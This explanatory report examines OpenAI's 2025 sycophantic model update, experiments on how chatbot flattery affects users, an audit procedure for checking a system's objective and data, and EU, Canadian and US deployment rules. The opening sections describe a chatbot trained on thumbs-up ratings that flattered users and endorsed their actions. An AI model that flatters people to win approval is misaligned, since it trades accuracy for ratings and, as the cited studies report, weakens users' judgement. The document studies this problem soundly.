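None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but hadn't made this research part of the launch process. The people who try out each new model by hand didn't name sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh these remarks against favourable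 measurements. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' approval, which the new signal had rewarded the model for winning. The makers of hospital risk scores had done something similar when they tested predictions of cost against actual cost. Only the testers had judged the model in a different way, and they couldn't say exactly what was wrong. Their unease was weak evidence, and a company that delayed every release because some testers disliked the model's tone might never release anything. But their unease was still a reason to look for a measure that didn't depend on approval.

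OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

So users' feedback contributed to the problem and also helped to expose it. Both were possible because a thumbs-up rates only one answer. A person may enjoy hearing that her first idea is brilliant but become suspicious when the chatbot says the same about her tenth. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines discussions in which some ChatGPT users said that if the chatbot would endorse any position, they could no longer tell which of its answers to believe.

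In the first of its two posts in spring 2025, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and said it was willing to block a release over the model's personality even if users in a trial liked it. OpenAI didn't explain in either post how it would measure long-term satisfaction, which could still be high among people who had received bad advice and never found out.

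### Whether people prefer flattery

Several later experiments asked people to rate flattering chatbots, and their results seem to conflict because they compared the flattery with different alternatives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested answers that either endorsed or disapproved of a person's behaviour in a conflict. Participants rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again.

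In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot gave the most useful advice.

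In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, four sets of instructions: one put accuracy first, two called for mild or strong flattery, and one left its usual manner unchanged. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering version 9%. About 400 people then used the four versions to discuss policy or get comments on an email. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

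In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants thought a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic was less useful and less enjoyable than one that imitated ordinary commercial products. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more flattery over time.

Together, the studies suggest that people like a chatbot to be about as agreeable as current ones are, and like it less if it criticises them freely. If so, tuning on ratings probably won't make chatbots ever more flattering, but it may still keep them much less accurate than the most accurate version available. The April update doesn't fully fit this pattern, since users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like a model that proved too flattering for general use, but OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much they liked it.

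### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and her co-authors first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The Decoder describes one case, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

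The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

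In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the answer and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its flattery affected them just as much. Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

These experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral answers as agreement. So they show that endorsement and criticism lead people to different conclusions, but not how far either moves people from what they would have thought alone. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who declined to apologise may have been right.

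Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who received no advice. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then in most rounds talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people moved 0.22 standard deviations away from their leaning, compared with decisions made without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite.

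The likely reason is that even a flattering adviser mentions facts people had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. The more sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their leanings less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't leave them significantly more extreme than having no advice.

This is reassuring about everyday decisions, but less so about the kind that Cheng and her co-authors studied. Someone who has just read the rules of an investment game has little pride at stake in a first guess. But a person who has argued with a friend may have been rehearsing their side for weeks, and an adviser who hears only that side can point out few facts they have overlooked.

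### Whose preferences should count

A company that gives less weight to users' ratings has to replace them with another standard, which may simply be its own idea of what is good for people. Adults are entitled to prefer encouragement to criticism, and some of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* valued the chatbot's warmth as support. The standards for calling an answer sycophantic are also open to dispute. Cheng and colleagues took their verdicts on who was in the wrong mainly from a Reddit forum, and they acknowledge that its members' norms may be those of a particular population.

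This objection is strongest against a company that ignores what users want, and weaker against one that has to choose which of their expressed preferences to build into its product. Twitter users engaged with angry political tweets but said they didn't want them, so ranking tweets by engagement overrode their stated preference. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, but participants in their own study were less satisfied with the version that put accuracy first.

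The case for ratings is also weaker because users give them before they know how the advice turns out. The man with the café plan presses the thumbs-up button before he has signed a lease, so he is rating how the answer felt. His opinion in two years might be a better guide to what he wanted from the advice. Ratings also leave out the views of other people the advice affects, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

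The simulated Twitter feed based on stated wishes left out much of what the other political side posted, so asking people to reflect first doesn't solve the problem. A designer who puts those posts back, or favours civil ones, is replacing the user's judgement with their own about public life. That may be justified, but the company can't then claim it only gives people what they asked for.

In 2025, OpenAI responded partly by offering users more control. It acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit everyone, pointed to the instructions users could already write, and promised a choice of personalities. This meets much of the objection, because a person who picks an encouraging chatbot in the settings knows what she is choosing and changes only the answers she gets. When a company trains on thumbs-up ratings, her approval of one flattering answer affects what everyone else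 receives. OpenAI would still have to choose the default for people who never open the settings.

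## How to audit an objective before deployment

OpenAI ran many tests on an update that made its model flatter users, but none of them measured flattery, because measuring it wasn't part of the launch process. An assumption audit is a way to find such gaps before a system goes live. Someone writes down what must be true for the system's objective and data to serve its purpose, then tries to show that some of it is false.

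Three published guides cover much of the work. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) draw on their work with dozens of organisations, mostly in health care. They ask an organisation to list every algorithm it uses, screen each one, retrain or drop those that fail, and put a senior "steward" in charge of repeating the exercise. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) sketch a five-part protocol of open questions. These cover the decision itself, whether the label measures the right thing, whether the inputs are defensibly linked to it, whether the data match the people and places where the system will run, and how these concerns weigh against others such as efficiency. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues give a framework for tracing how a label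 got into the records and what could have distorted it.

None of the three sets out the whole audit in order, with a stopping point. The table combines their advice with precautions against the failures at HMRC and elsewhere.

| Step | Who does it | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose without mentioning data | The official who will answer for the results | The people in charge want different things |
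| 2. Name the intended target | That official, with staff who make the decision now and people subject to it | Nobody will choose between competing targets |
| 3. List what each data field records, who recorded it and why | An analyst, with the people who enter the data | Nobody can explain a field that the score depends on |
| 4. Write down what must be true for the proxy to serve | The analyst, then an outsider who tries to refute it | An essential assumption is false, or nothing could test it |
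| 5. List who bears each error | The official, with people who would bear them | The worst error falls on people who couldn't notice or contest it |
| 6. Test | Analysts who didn't build the system | Defensible choices give very different results and nobody can justify one of them |
| 7. Pilot the exact version that will run | The staff who will run it | Anything important changes, which calls for a new pilot |
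| 8. Set conditions for withdrawal | The official, in writing, before launch | Nobody has the authority to switch the system off |

In an invented example of how the steps work, a school has 1,000 pupils due to sit a maths exam and 100 places in an after-school tutoring scheme. A supplier offers to rank the pupils by computer and can predict exam failure, absence, or how much each pupil would gain from tutoring.

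### From the purpose to the records

The head teacher's goal is that as few pupils as possible leave without passing maths. If she had written instead that fewer pupils should have attendance below 90%, she would already have chosen a database column to stand in for that goal. People who buy software often don't know which column their supplier chose. Obermeyer and colleagues sketch a conversation in which a hospital manager says that her "risk engine" predicts risk, and only the supplier's brochure shows that it predicts next year's costs.

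Coston and colleagues suggest finding the intended target by asking what question the staff would put to an oracle that knew the future. For a child-abuse hotline, it might be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The head teacher would need to ask whether each pupil would pass with tutoring and whether he would pass without it. The school can answer at most one of these questions from exam failures, and it can't answer either from absences.

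Guerdan and colleagues describe a related exercise called the Oracle Test, in which the staff imagine that the model predicts its proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. The head teacher could have a flawless list of the pupils who will fail and still not know which of them tutoring would help. Any remaining worry is about the target, so a more accurate model won't remove it.

The next step, which takes longer, is to check how the data was recorded. In this school, form tutors take the register at nine o'clock, so a girl who arrives at twenty past after taking her brother to nursery is marked absent for the morning. Mock exam marks exist only for pupils who came in that day. HMRC's passenger lists needed the same check, since airlines had recorded who was due to fly and not who flew. Obermeyer and colleagues give a similar example from American clinics, which use patients' past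 missed appointments to predict who won't turn up. The clinics want to know who will choose not to come, but the records also count people who had no transport.

An audit also needs to explain blank entries. One partner organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with high blood sugar. A model trained on all patients would have treated those without a test as if their blood sugar were low, when some had never seen a doctor. The organisation instead trained the model only on tested patients, used it to score the untested ones, and planned to post home testing kits to those with the highest scores. This approach still assumes that untested patients resemble tested ones with similar records, but the home test results will show whether they do.

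The analyst then writes the assumptions out as sentences that could be false. If the school ranks by failure, the pupils most likely to fail must be the ones tutoring helps most. If it ranks by absence, pupils who miss lessons must turn up for tutoring after school. If it ranks by gain, the records must show how similar pupils do both with and without tutoring. Coston and colleagues suggest also asking for which people the proxy will differ from the oracle's answer. For example, poor families and families of colour are more likely to be reported to a hotline repeatedly, whatever the real danger to the child.

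Who bears each error depends on what the system allocates. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that a quick first look at a patient in an emergency department takes few resources, so missing a critical case matters much more than checking a healthy patient. Places on a care programme are scarce, so a wasted place is one that a sick patient doesn't get. Tutoring places are scarce too. If one goes to a pupil who would have passed anyway, that pupil loses an hour after school, but another pupil may fail an exam and will probably never learn how close she came to getting a place.

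### Comparing lists under different targets

An auditor can start by producing a list of people for each plausible target and counting how many appear on more than one list. The figures below assume perfect knowledge, so the school would have to estimate them.

| Pupils | Number | Fail without tutoring | Fail with tutoring | Places, by failure | Places, by absence | Places, by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
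| Far behind, often absent | 40 | 90% | 85% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Far behind, attend regularly | 60 | 90% | 80% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Just short of a pass, often absent | 60 | 50% | 35% | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Just short of a pass, attend regularly | 140 | 50% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| On course to pass | 700 | 5% | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra passes expected | | | | 8 | 11 | 30 |

Without tutoring, 225 pupils would fail. Even if the supplier's model of failure were perfectly accurate, the school would get only 8 extra passes from using it, compared with 30 from ranking pupils by gain. The failure and absence lists share 40 pupils, but neither shares any with the gain list.

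Obermeyer and colleagues recommend a chart to reveal this kind of fault. The analyst groups people into score bands along the horizontal axis and plots the average of the intended target for each band, with a separate line for each group of people the organisation is worried about. If two groups have the same score but different needs, their lines separate. If the score works, the lines stay together and rise from left to right. In the school, pupils with a 5% risk of failing gain 2 percentage points from tutoring, those with a 50% risk gain 25.5 on average, and those with a 90% risk gain only 8. The line rises and then falls, so it is a mistake to give tutoring first to the pupils most likely to fail.

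The intended target is often missing from the data, so the analyst has to use several imperfect proxies. In what Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation, the analyst trains a model on one proxy and checks how well it predicts the others. If a model of foster-care placement also predicts injuries treated in hospital, as Allegheny County's did to some extent, that is evidence for using placement as the label. The evidence is weaker when the proxies share a flaw. For example, medical bills and hospital visits both depend on a patient getting to a doctor, so they can agree and both be wrong.

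### Checking what the score should not predict

A questionnaire meant to detect depression is of little use for choosing a treatment if it detects anxiety just as well. Psychologists call the ability to tell the two apart discriminant validity. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the statistician Amanda Coston turns this idea into a test for predictive models. The auditor chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the intended target, and an impermissible one, such as gender, that the score should not predict. Each proxy must be a yes-or-no fact. With several permissible proxies, the test runs as follows.

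1. For each outcome separately, the auditor uses some held-back cases to convert the score into a calibrated probability.
2. For each person and outcome, the auditor works out a loss, which is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A q of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a q of 0.1 gives 2.30.
3. Within each person, the auditor ranks the outcomes from the smallest loss (best predicted) to the largest, and notes the rank of the impermissible proxy.
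4. The auditor averages that rank over everybody. If there are M permissible proxies and the model predicts all the outcomes equally well, the average should be about (M + 2)/2, which is 2.5 when M is 3.
5. To see how far the average could stray by luck, the auditor shuffles the losses within each person many times. The model passes if its real average is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, meaning that it predicts the impermissible proxy worse than the others.

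Coston tried this on records of American law students, using a model that predicted from college grades and an admission test whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, grades at graduation, and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three proxies for 45.7% of students and better than all three for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91%. A version trained to remove information about race also failed.

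That 91% exaggerates the problem, because the test makes any outcome that is nearly always the same look well predicted. In these data, 93% of students were White. After step 1, a score containing no information would give everyone a 93% chance of being White, so the loss on race would be 0.07 for every White student. It would also give everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades, so the loss on grades would be 0.69. Race would then look better predicted than grades for 93% of students. The usual accuracy measure doesn't have this fault, because guessing scores 0.5 on it whatever the mix of students. On that measure, the model scored 0.63 for the grades it was built to predict and 0.89 for race, so there is still a real problem at the law schools.

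The second trial's result is less clear. With re-arrest as the permissible proxy, COMPAS, the American score for reoffending, failed the tests for race and for being under 25. It failed narrowly on race (p = 0.0255, where a pass needed 0.025). On the usual accuracy measure, COMPAS scored 0.70 for re-arrest and 0.69 for being under 25. The score is evidently closely tied to youth, but defendants under 25 were a minority, which made the age test harder to pass than it looks.

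Coston stresses that a failure is inconclusive, since the sample may be too small. A pass is also limited evidence, because a score can predict arrest better than it predicts race even if arrest is a poor measure of crime. An auditor should at least run the accuracy comparison alongside the test. In the school, the auditor would check whether the score predicts exam results better than it predicts which pupils get free school meals.

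### Looking for the effects of earlier decisions

Guerdan and colleagues list five ways in which a label can mislead, and four of them arise only under decision dependency. All five could happen in the school:

- The exam may be a poor measure of whether a pupil can do maths (measurement error).
- Past tutoring changed some of the results (intervention effects).
- Each pupil's record contains a result with tutoring or a result without it, never both (selective labels).
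- Teachers chose some kinds of pupil for tutoring more often than others (selection bias).
- Something the records leave out, such as keenness, affected both the teachers' choice and the result (confounding).

If the records show which pupils had tutoring, the analyst can check that some pupils of every kind went without it. The analyst can then retrain the model on only the pupils who had no tutoring, as researchers did with the uninvestigated hotline calls, and see whether the ranking changes.

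Confounding is harder to catch. Suppose that last year 140 pupils were just short of a pass and attended regularly, and teachers tutored the keenest half. Keen pupils fail 40% of the time without tutoring and 10% with it. The others fail 60% of the time without it and 30% with it. Tutoring therefore lowers the failure rate by 30 points in both groups. But the records cover only keen pupils who were tutored, 10% of whom failed, and other pupils who were not, 60% of whom failed. Subtracting one rate from the other gives an apparent gain of 50 points.

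Once the school uses the score, the score will also affect results. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives unemployment as a case where a seemingly accurate prediction of high risk can fulfil itself, and pneumonia triage as a case where an accurate prediction of low risk can defeat itself. The school could guard against this by still allocating a few places each year without the score, for comparison.

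### Changing the weights, the horizon and the number of places

Some choices have no right answer in the data. The analyst can still change each one and count how many people gain or lose a place.

So far the objective has counted passes, so a pupil who climbs from 10 marks to 25 and still fails adds nothing to it. Suppose that among pupils who attend regularly, tutoring adds 12 marks for those far behind and 8 for those just short, and that it adds less for everyone else. Ranking by marks gained would move 60 of the 100 places to pupils who are far behind. The school would gain 1,040 marks instead of 800, but 18 extra passes instead of 30. The head teacher has to decide whether she meant marks or passes, and her statement of purpose suggests passes.

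The horizon matters even more here. Suppose that three-quarters of the regular attenders who narrowly fail in June pass a resit in November, and that no one else does. If the school counts passes by November, the gain from tutoring those pupils falls from 30 points to 7.5, because most of them would have passed anyway. The best list now has 60 pupils who are just short and often absent, and 40 who are far behind and attend regularly. None of these 100 pupils were on the best list when the school counted only June passes.

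Capacity sets the threshold in this school, so the useful test is to vary the number of places. With the June exam as the horizon, another 40 places would add 12 passes, because 40 more pupils have a gain of 30 points. The next 60 places would add only 9. The school therefore has a good case for asking for 140 places and a weaker one for 200.

These swings don't show that the model is faulty. A head teacher who sees that every place depends on whether resits count can choose a date and explain it to parents, but she isn't ready to launch if she can't defend either date.

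### The pilot and the conditions for stopping

The records don't reliably show how much pupils gain from tutoring, so the school has to measure it. It could split its 100 places equally between the four groups at risk of failing and draw lots within each group to choose the 25 pupils who get tutoring. Keenness no longer matters, because chance decides who is tutored.

The lottery would produce about 15 extra passes in its first year, half as many as the best list would but nearly twice as many as the supplier's failure score would. After one year, the estimated gain of 30 points for regular attenders who are just short would have a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, which is enough to show that tutoring works for them. Regular attenders who are far behind would have an estimated gain of 10 points. The 20-point difference between the two groups would have a margin of about 26,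 so the school would need about four years at this rate, or three other schools doing the same, to be reasonably sure which group gains more.

A pilot's results apply only to the version tested. If tutors worked with two pupils at a time in the pilot but will teach groups of eight in the full scheme, the school has learned little about the full scheme. HMRC made this mistake when it moved its payroll check after its pilot.

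It also matters whether the institution can act on what the system finds. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two tools in a large national school system. One screens young children's health by estimating their body measurements from photographs, and the other assesses children's reading aloud to find those who may struggle to learn. The health tool had a working model within two months, but getting permission to collect data in more schools took over six more months. Before the reading tool could go further, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the scores, protocols to avoid stigmatising labels, and a way to refer the children it identified. Both tools were still at or near the pilot stage when the paper was written. Legara and colleagues propose sorting projects into no-go, pilot only, or ready for wider use, based on approvals, data, human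 oversight, money and law.

Conditions for withdrawal are easiest to agree on before anyone has staked their reputation on the system. The head teacher might write that the school will return to its old method if the lottery shows a gain below 10 points after two years, if more than a fifth of the places go unused, or if the exam changes. Obermeyer and colleagues say that an organisation should suspend an algorithm it can't repair, and they want regular audits because equipment, patients and uses change. They leave the thresholds to each organisation. A hospital that bought the sepsis warning tool from Epic, an American health software company, could have benefited from setting one. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on the usual accuracy measure. An outside study in 2021 measured 0.63, and by then hundreds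 of hospitals had the tool.

### Whether audits change decisions

The evidence for these procedures is thin and comes mostly from the people who wrote them. Obermeyer and colleagues report that their partners found bias, retrained models and, in the emergency department, began work on a better triage tool. The maker of the care-programme score also changed its label in an experiment with researchers. But these accounts come from the advisers and concern organisations that had asked for help. None of the three guides compares projects that followed it with similar projects that didn't.

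Coston and colleagues call their questions a skeleton and say that practitioners and other stakeholders must help shape the detailed version. They are wary of checklists because yes-or-no questions discourage thought, and a list of things to finish before release assumes that the release will happen. Their protocol instead starts with the question of whether a model is appropriate at all. Legara and colleagues say that their framework has not been validated. They built it from the same two school projects they use to illustrate it, so those projects can't show that it works elsewhere.

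Some systems changed or stopped, usually under outside pressure. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis tool after the study and a series of news reports. Oregon dropped a tool for choosing which families to investigate after critics published evidence of racial bias in a similar tool in Allegheny County. But HMRC's scheme passed a formal review, and the auditors of the Latin American child-protection system don't know whether anyone took their advice. An audit probably won't have much effect unless someone has the power to refuse the system or the findings might be published.

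Laboratory research is less helpful than it could be. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with algorithmic advice, and 66 of them treated the recorded label as the truth, gave the person and the computer the same information, and assumed that decisions don't change outcomes. Researchers in such experiments count it as an error when people ignore the computer, but in a real office people may ignore it because it predicts the wrong thing.

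### Whether a better target is enough

Obermeyer and colleagues are optimistic about repairing flawed models, because they think the wrong target is by far the most common fault and that models retrained on a better one "just work better, for everyone". Wang and colleagues disagree. They use the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. In a 2023 draft, they argued that this practice is presumptively illegitimate. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they make the slightly different claim that it fails on its own terms.

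"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and a commercial score that colleges use to choose which students to help. It lists seven recurring flaws. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the proxy may not match the target, the training data may not match the place of use, and people's futures are hard to predict. Performance also differs between groups in ways that technical fixes don't remove, a proper right of appeal cancels the savings from automation, and people change their behaviour to suit the score.

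A better target would fix the mismatch and help with the problem of good predictions and bad decisions, if the new target is the gain from acting. It wouldn't do much about the other problems. One pre-trial risk score is based on data from courts in 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead to too many detentions. The proposed LYFT score for kidneys targeted years of life gained from a transplant, which is close to what many critics of the British liver score want. Wang and colleagues object that it would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant.

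Defenders of algorithms reply that human decision-makers are far from perfect. In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, researchers who had exposed flaws in the hospital score make this point and write that algorithms hold great promise for improving on human decisions. Wang and colleagues summarise two more detailed defences. Johnson and Zhang argue that officials who write eligibility rules by hand rarely state their goals precisely or check whether the rules meet them, and that the resulting categories are crude. Kleinberg and co-authors argue that many decisions need only a forecast. For example, somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and the umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

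The umbrella argument is the weaker of the two. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real problem in which a prediction alone made the best intervention clear. This holds for the school too, because knowing which students will fail doesn't tell it which ones tutoring will help. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues more broadly for studying the effects of introducing such systems, instead of treating them as isolated prediction tasks.

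The argument from comparison is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues find concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight of their cases, but they sometimes count circumstantial evidence, and a flaw can be present but small. Their leading illustration, a state that licenses teenage drivers by predicted accident risk, is fictional, so they chose its failures. The flaws also occur outside machine learning. HMRC's travel rule had several of them, though it falls outside their definition because officials wrote it by hand. Teachers choosing pupils for tutoring can be biased, and are seldom asked for their reasons.

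A comparison between a score and people is fair only if it uses an outcome that neither of them influenced. A score usually predicts the label it was trained on better than people do. The Colorado trial of child-protection scores used hospital injuries as its outcome. Teams that could see a score did better than teams that couldn't, though they didn't follow it closely.

The school can make the same comparison. Suppose its teachers, choosing on their own, would give 50 places to regular attenders who are just short of a pass, 30 to regular attenders who are far behind, and 20 to pupils who are just short and often absent. That would produce 21 extra passes, compared with 8 from the failure score, 11 from the absence score and 30 from the gain ranking. If the school compared the teachers with the failure score only on how well each identified the pupils who would fail, it would replace the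 teachers with a score that produces 13 fewer extra passes.

The school could also get its 30 passes without a model. It could draw lots for the places among all pupils with good attendance and a mock mark just below the pass line. Wang and colleagues note that well-designed formulas simple enough to work out by hand have matched machine learning on a range of tasks. Parents could check this rule themselves, and a pupil left out because of a wrong mark could show the school the mock paper.

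## What official rules require before deployment

When HMRC stopped Child Benefit payments because of airline bookings, it had legal permission to use the data and had run the pilot that British data-sharing law required. Many official checks, like these, concern whether officials obtained the data lawfully, keep them secure and have recorded them accurately. American hospital bills could pass all those checks and still be a poor measure of illness. To catch that mistake, a rule would have to require someone to state what the system optimises and what its data mean, and someone to test both statements. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to write these things down but is much vaguer about testing them.

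### Who the AI Act covers, and from when

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including school admissions, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, emergency triage and policing. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Neither list includes ranking social media feeds.

The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It set the start date for Annex I products at 2 August 2028. Its stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national supervisors weren't ready.

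Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep using it indefinitely without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

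The Act may also not cover simple systems. According to its preamble, it should not apply to programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not have applied to HMRC's travel rule even in an EU country.

### What developers must write down

The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, sets out how developers of high-risk systems must manage their data. Among other things, they must address their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". This requirement resembles the audit step of writing down what must be true for a proxy to serve its purpose. Under this rule, the developers of the hospital care score would have had to write that they were treating next year's spending as a measure of need.

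Article 10 also requires developers to consider the original purpose of collecting any personal data and to identify gaps in the data. They must look for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". For example, a child-protection score may send an investigator to a family's home, and the visit then adds to the file used for later scores.

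The article sets no standard of evidence for the assumptions and doesn't require an outsider to try to refute them. It does require data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A lenient regulator might accept bills as data for finding the sickest patients because the bills are accurate, though a stricter one might say they aren't relevant enough. Developers searching for bias could also miss the problem if they only compared predicted costs with actual costs for each racial group.

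For high-risk systems that don't learn from data, these requirements apply only to the data used for testing.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires a system's technical documentation to describe what the system is "designed to optimise for", how much the different parameters matter, and the reasoning and assumptions behind the main design choices. Developers must also explain why their performance measures are appropriate. This last requirement may be the most useful, because the hospital tool's developers would have had to defend judging a measure of need by how well it predicted cost.

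The weights get less attention. Annex IV mentions trade-offs, but only those between technical ways of meeting the Act's requirements. A threshold that treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm arguably counts as a main design choice, but nothing in the list specifically requires the developer to justify that ratio.

Few people will read this documentation, because developers write it for national authorities and the outside bodies that certify some systems, and the Act doesn't require them to publish it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need outside certification. Developers of the other systems check their own compliance.

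### What public bodies must assess

The European Commission's *Article 27* separately requires a public body that buys a high-risk system to assess, before first using it, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty also applies to private organisations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to systems that run critical infrastructure or to Annex I products.

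A council that buys a score for child-protection referrals has to describe how it will use the score, for how long and how often, and which people the score is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those people, how staff will oversee the system, and what the council will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The council could complete all of this without asking whether a child's removal from home is a good measure of danger. The question might come up under risks of harm, since the council must consider what the developer tells it about the system. But a council could still fill in every box if it considered only data breaches and unfair treatment by staff.

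The assessment is better suited to catching changes after a pilot. If the council thinks any of its answers is out of date, it has to update them. Under a rule like this, HMRC would have had a reason to revisit its assessment when it moved the payroll check. But the body using the system decides whether something has changed.

The council must send its results to the national authority that supervises AI products. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, which is open to the public except for entries on certain uses, such as policing and migration. Since the Omnibus, they can reuse parts of the assessment they already do under data-protection law. This saves work, though an official might copy the answers about privacy without assessing anything else.

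*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that member states can require public bodies to carry out a more rigorous assessment before deployment, because Article 27 sets only a minimum. The duties on developers, however, are meant to be uniform across the EU. On this reading, a country could forbid its own agencies to use a score until they had tested the developer's choice of label, but it couldn't make developers defend that choice more fully than the Act requires.

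### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. It covers systems that assist or replace officials, including ones that follow fixed rules. Before launch, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The questionnaire puts the system in one of four levels according to its likely impact. Qualified experts must also review any system above the lowest level, and the department must publish their review or a summary. Departments have to check their data for bias and confirm that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date.

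In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, and whether the data suit that purpose. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

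| Rule | What it requires about the objective | What it requires about the data | Who does the work | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, developers | State what the system optimises for | State assumptions about what the data measure | The developer | Not the technical documentation |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Describe how the system will be used | Nothing specific | The public body or company using it | A summary from public authorities, with exceptions |
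| Canadian directive | Describe the project and its likely impact | Check relevance, accuracy and bias | The department, plus experts above the lowest level | The assessment results and at least a summary of any expert review |
| US memorandum | State the purpose and expected benefit | Check suitability for the purpose | The agency, with an internal reviewer | A list of AI uses and summaries of waivers |

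The AI Act comes closest to requiring a written objective function, while Canada makes more of its assessment public. The American requirement to check whether data suit the purpose is arguably the most direct test of a proxy, but the memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish the result. It also doesn't apply to states, counties or private hospitals, which use most of the American tools discussed earlier.

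### An Australian tool that assessors couldn't overrule

In October 2026, Australia's ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much government-funded help older people get at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. The national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the algorithm as rules-based.

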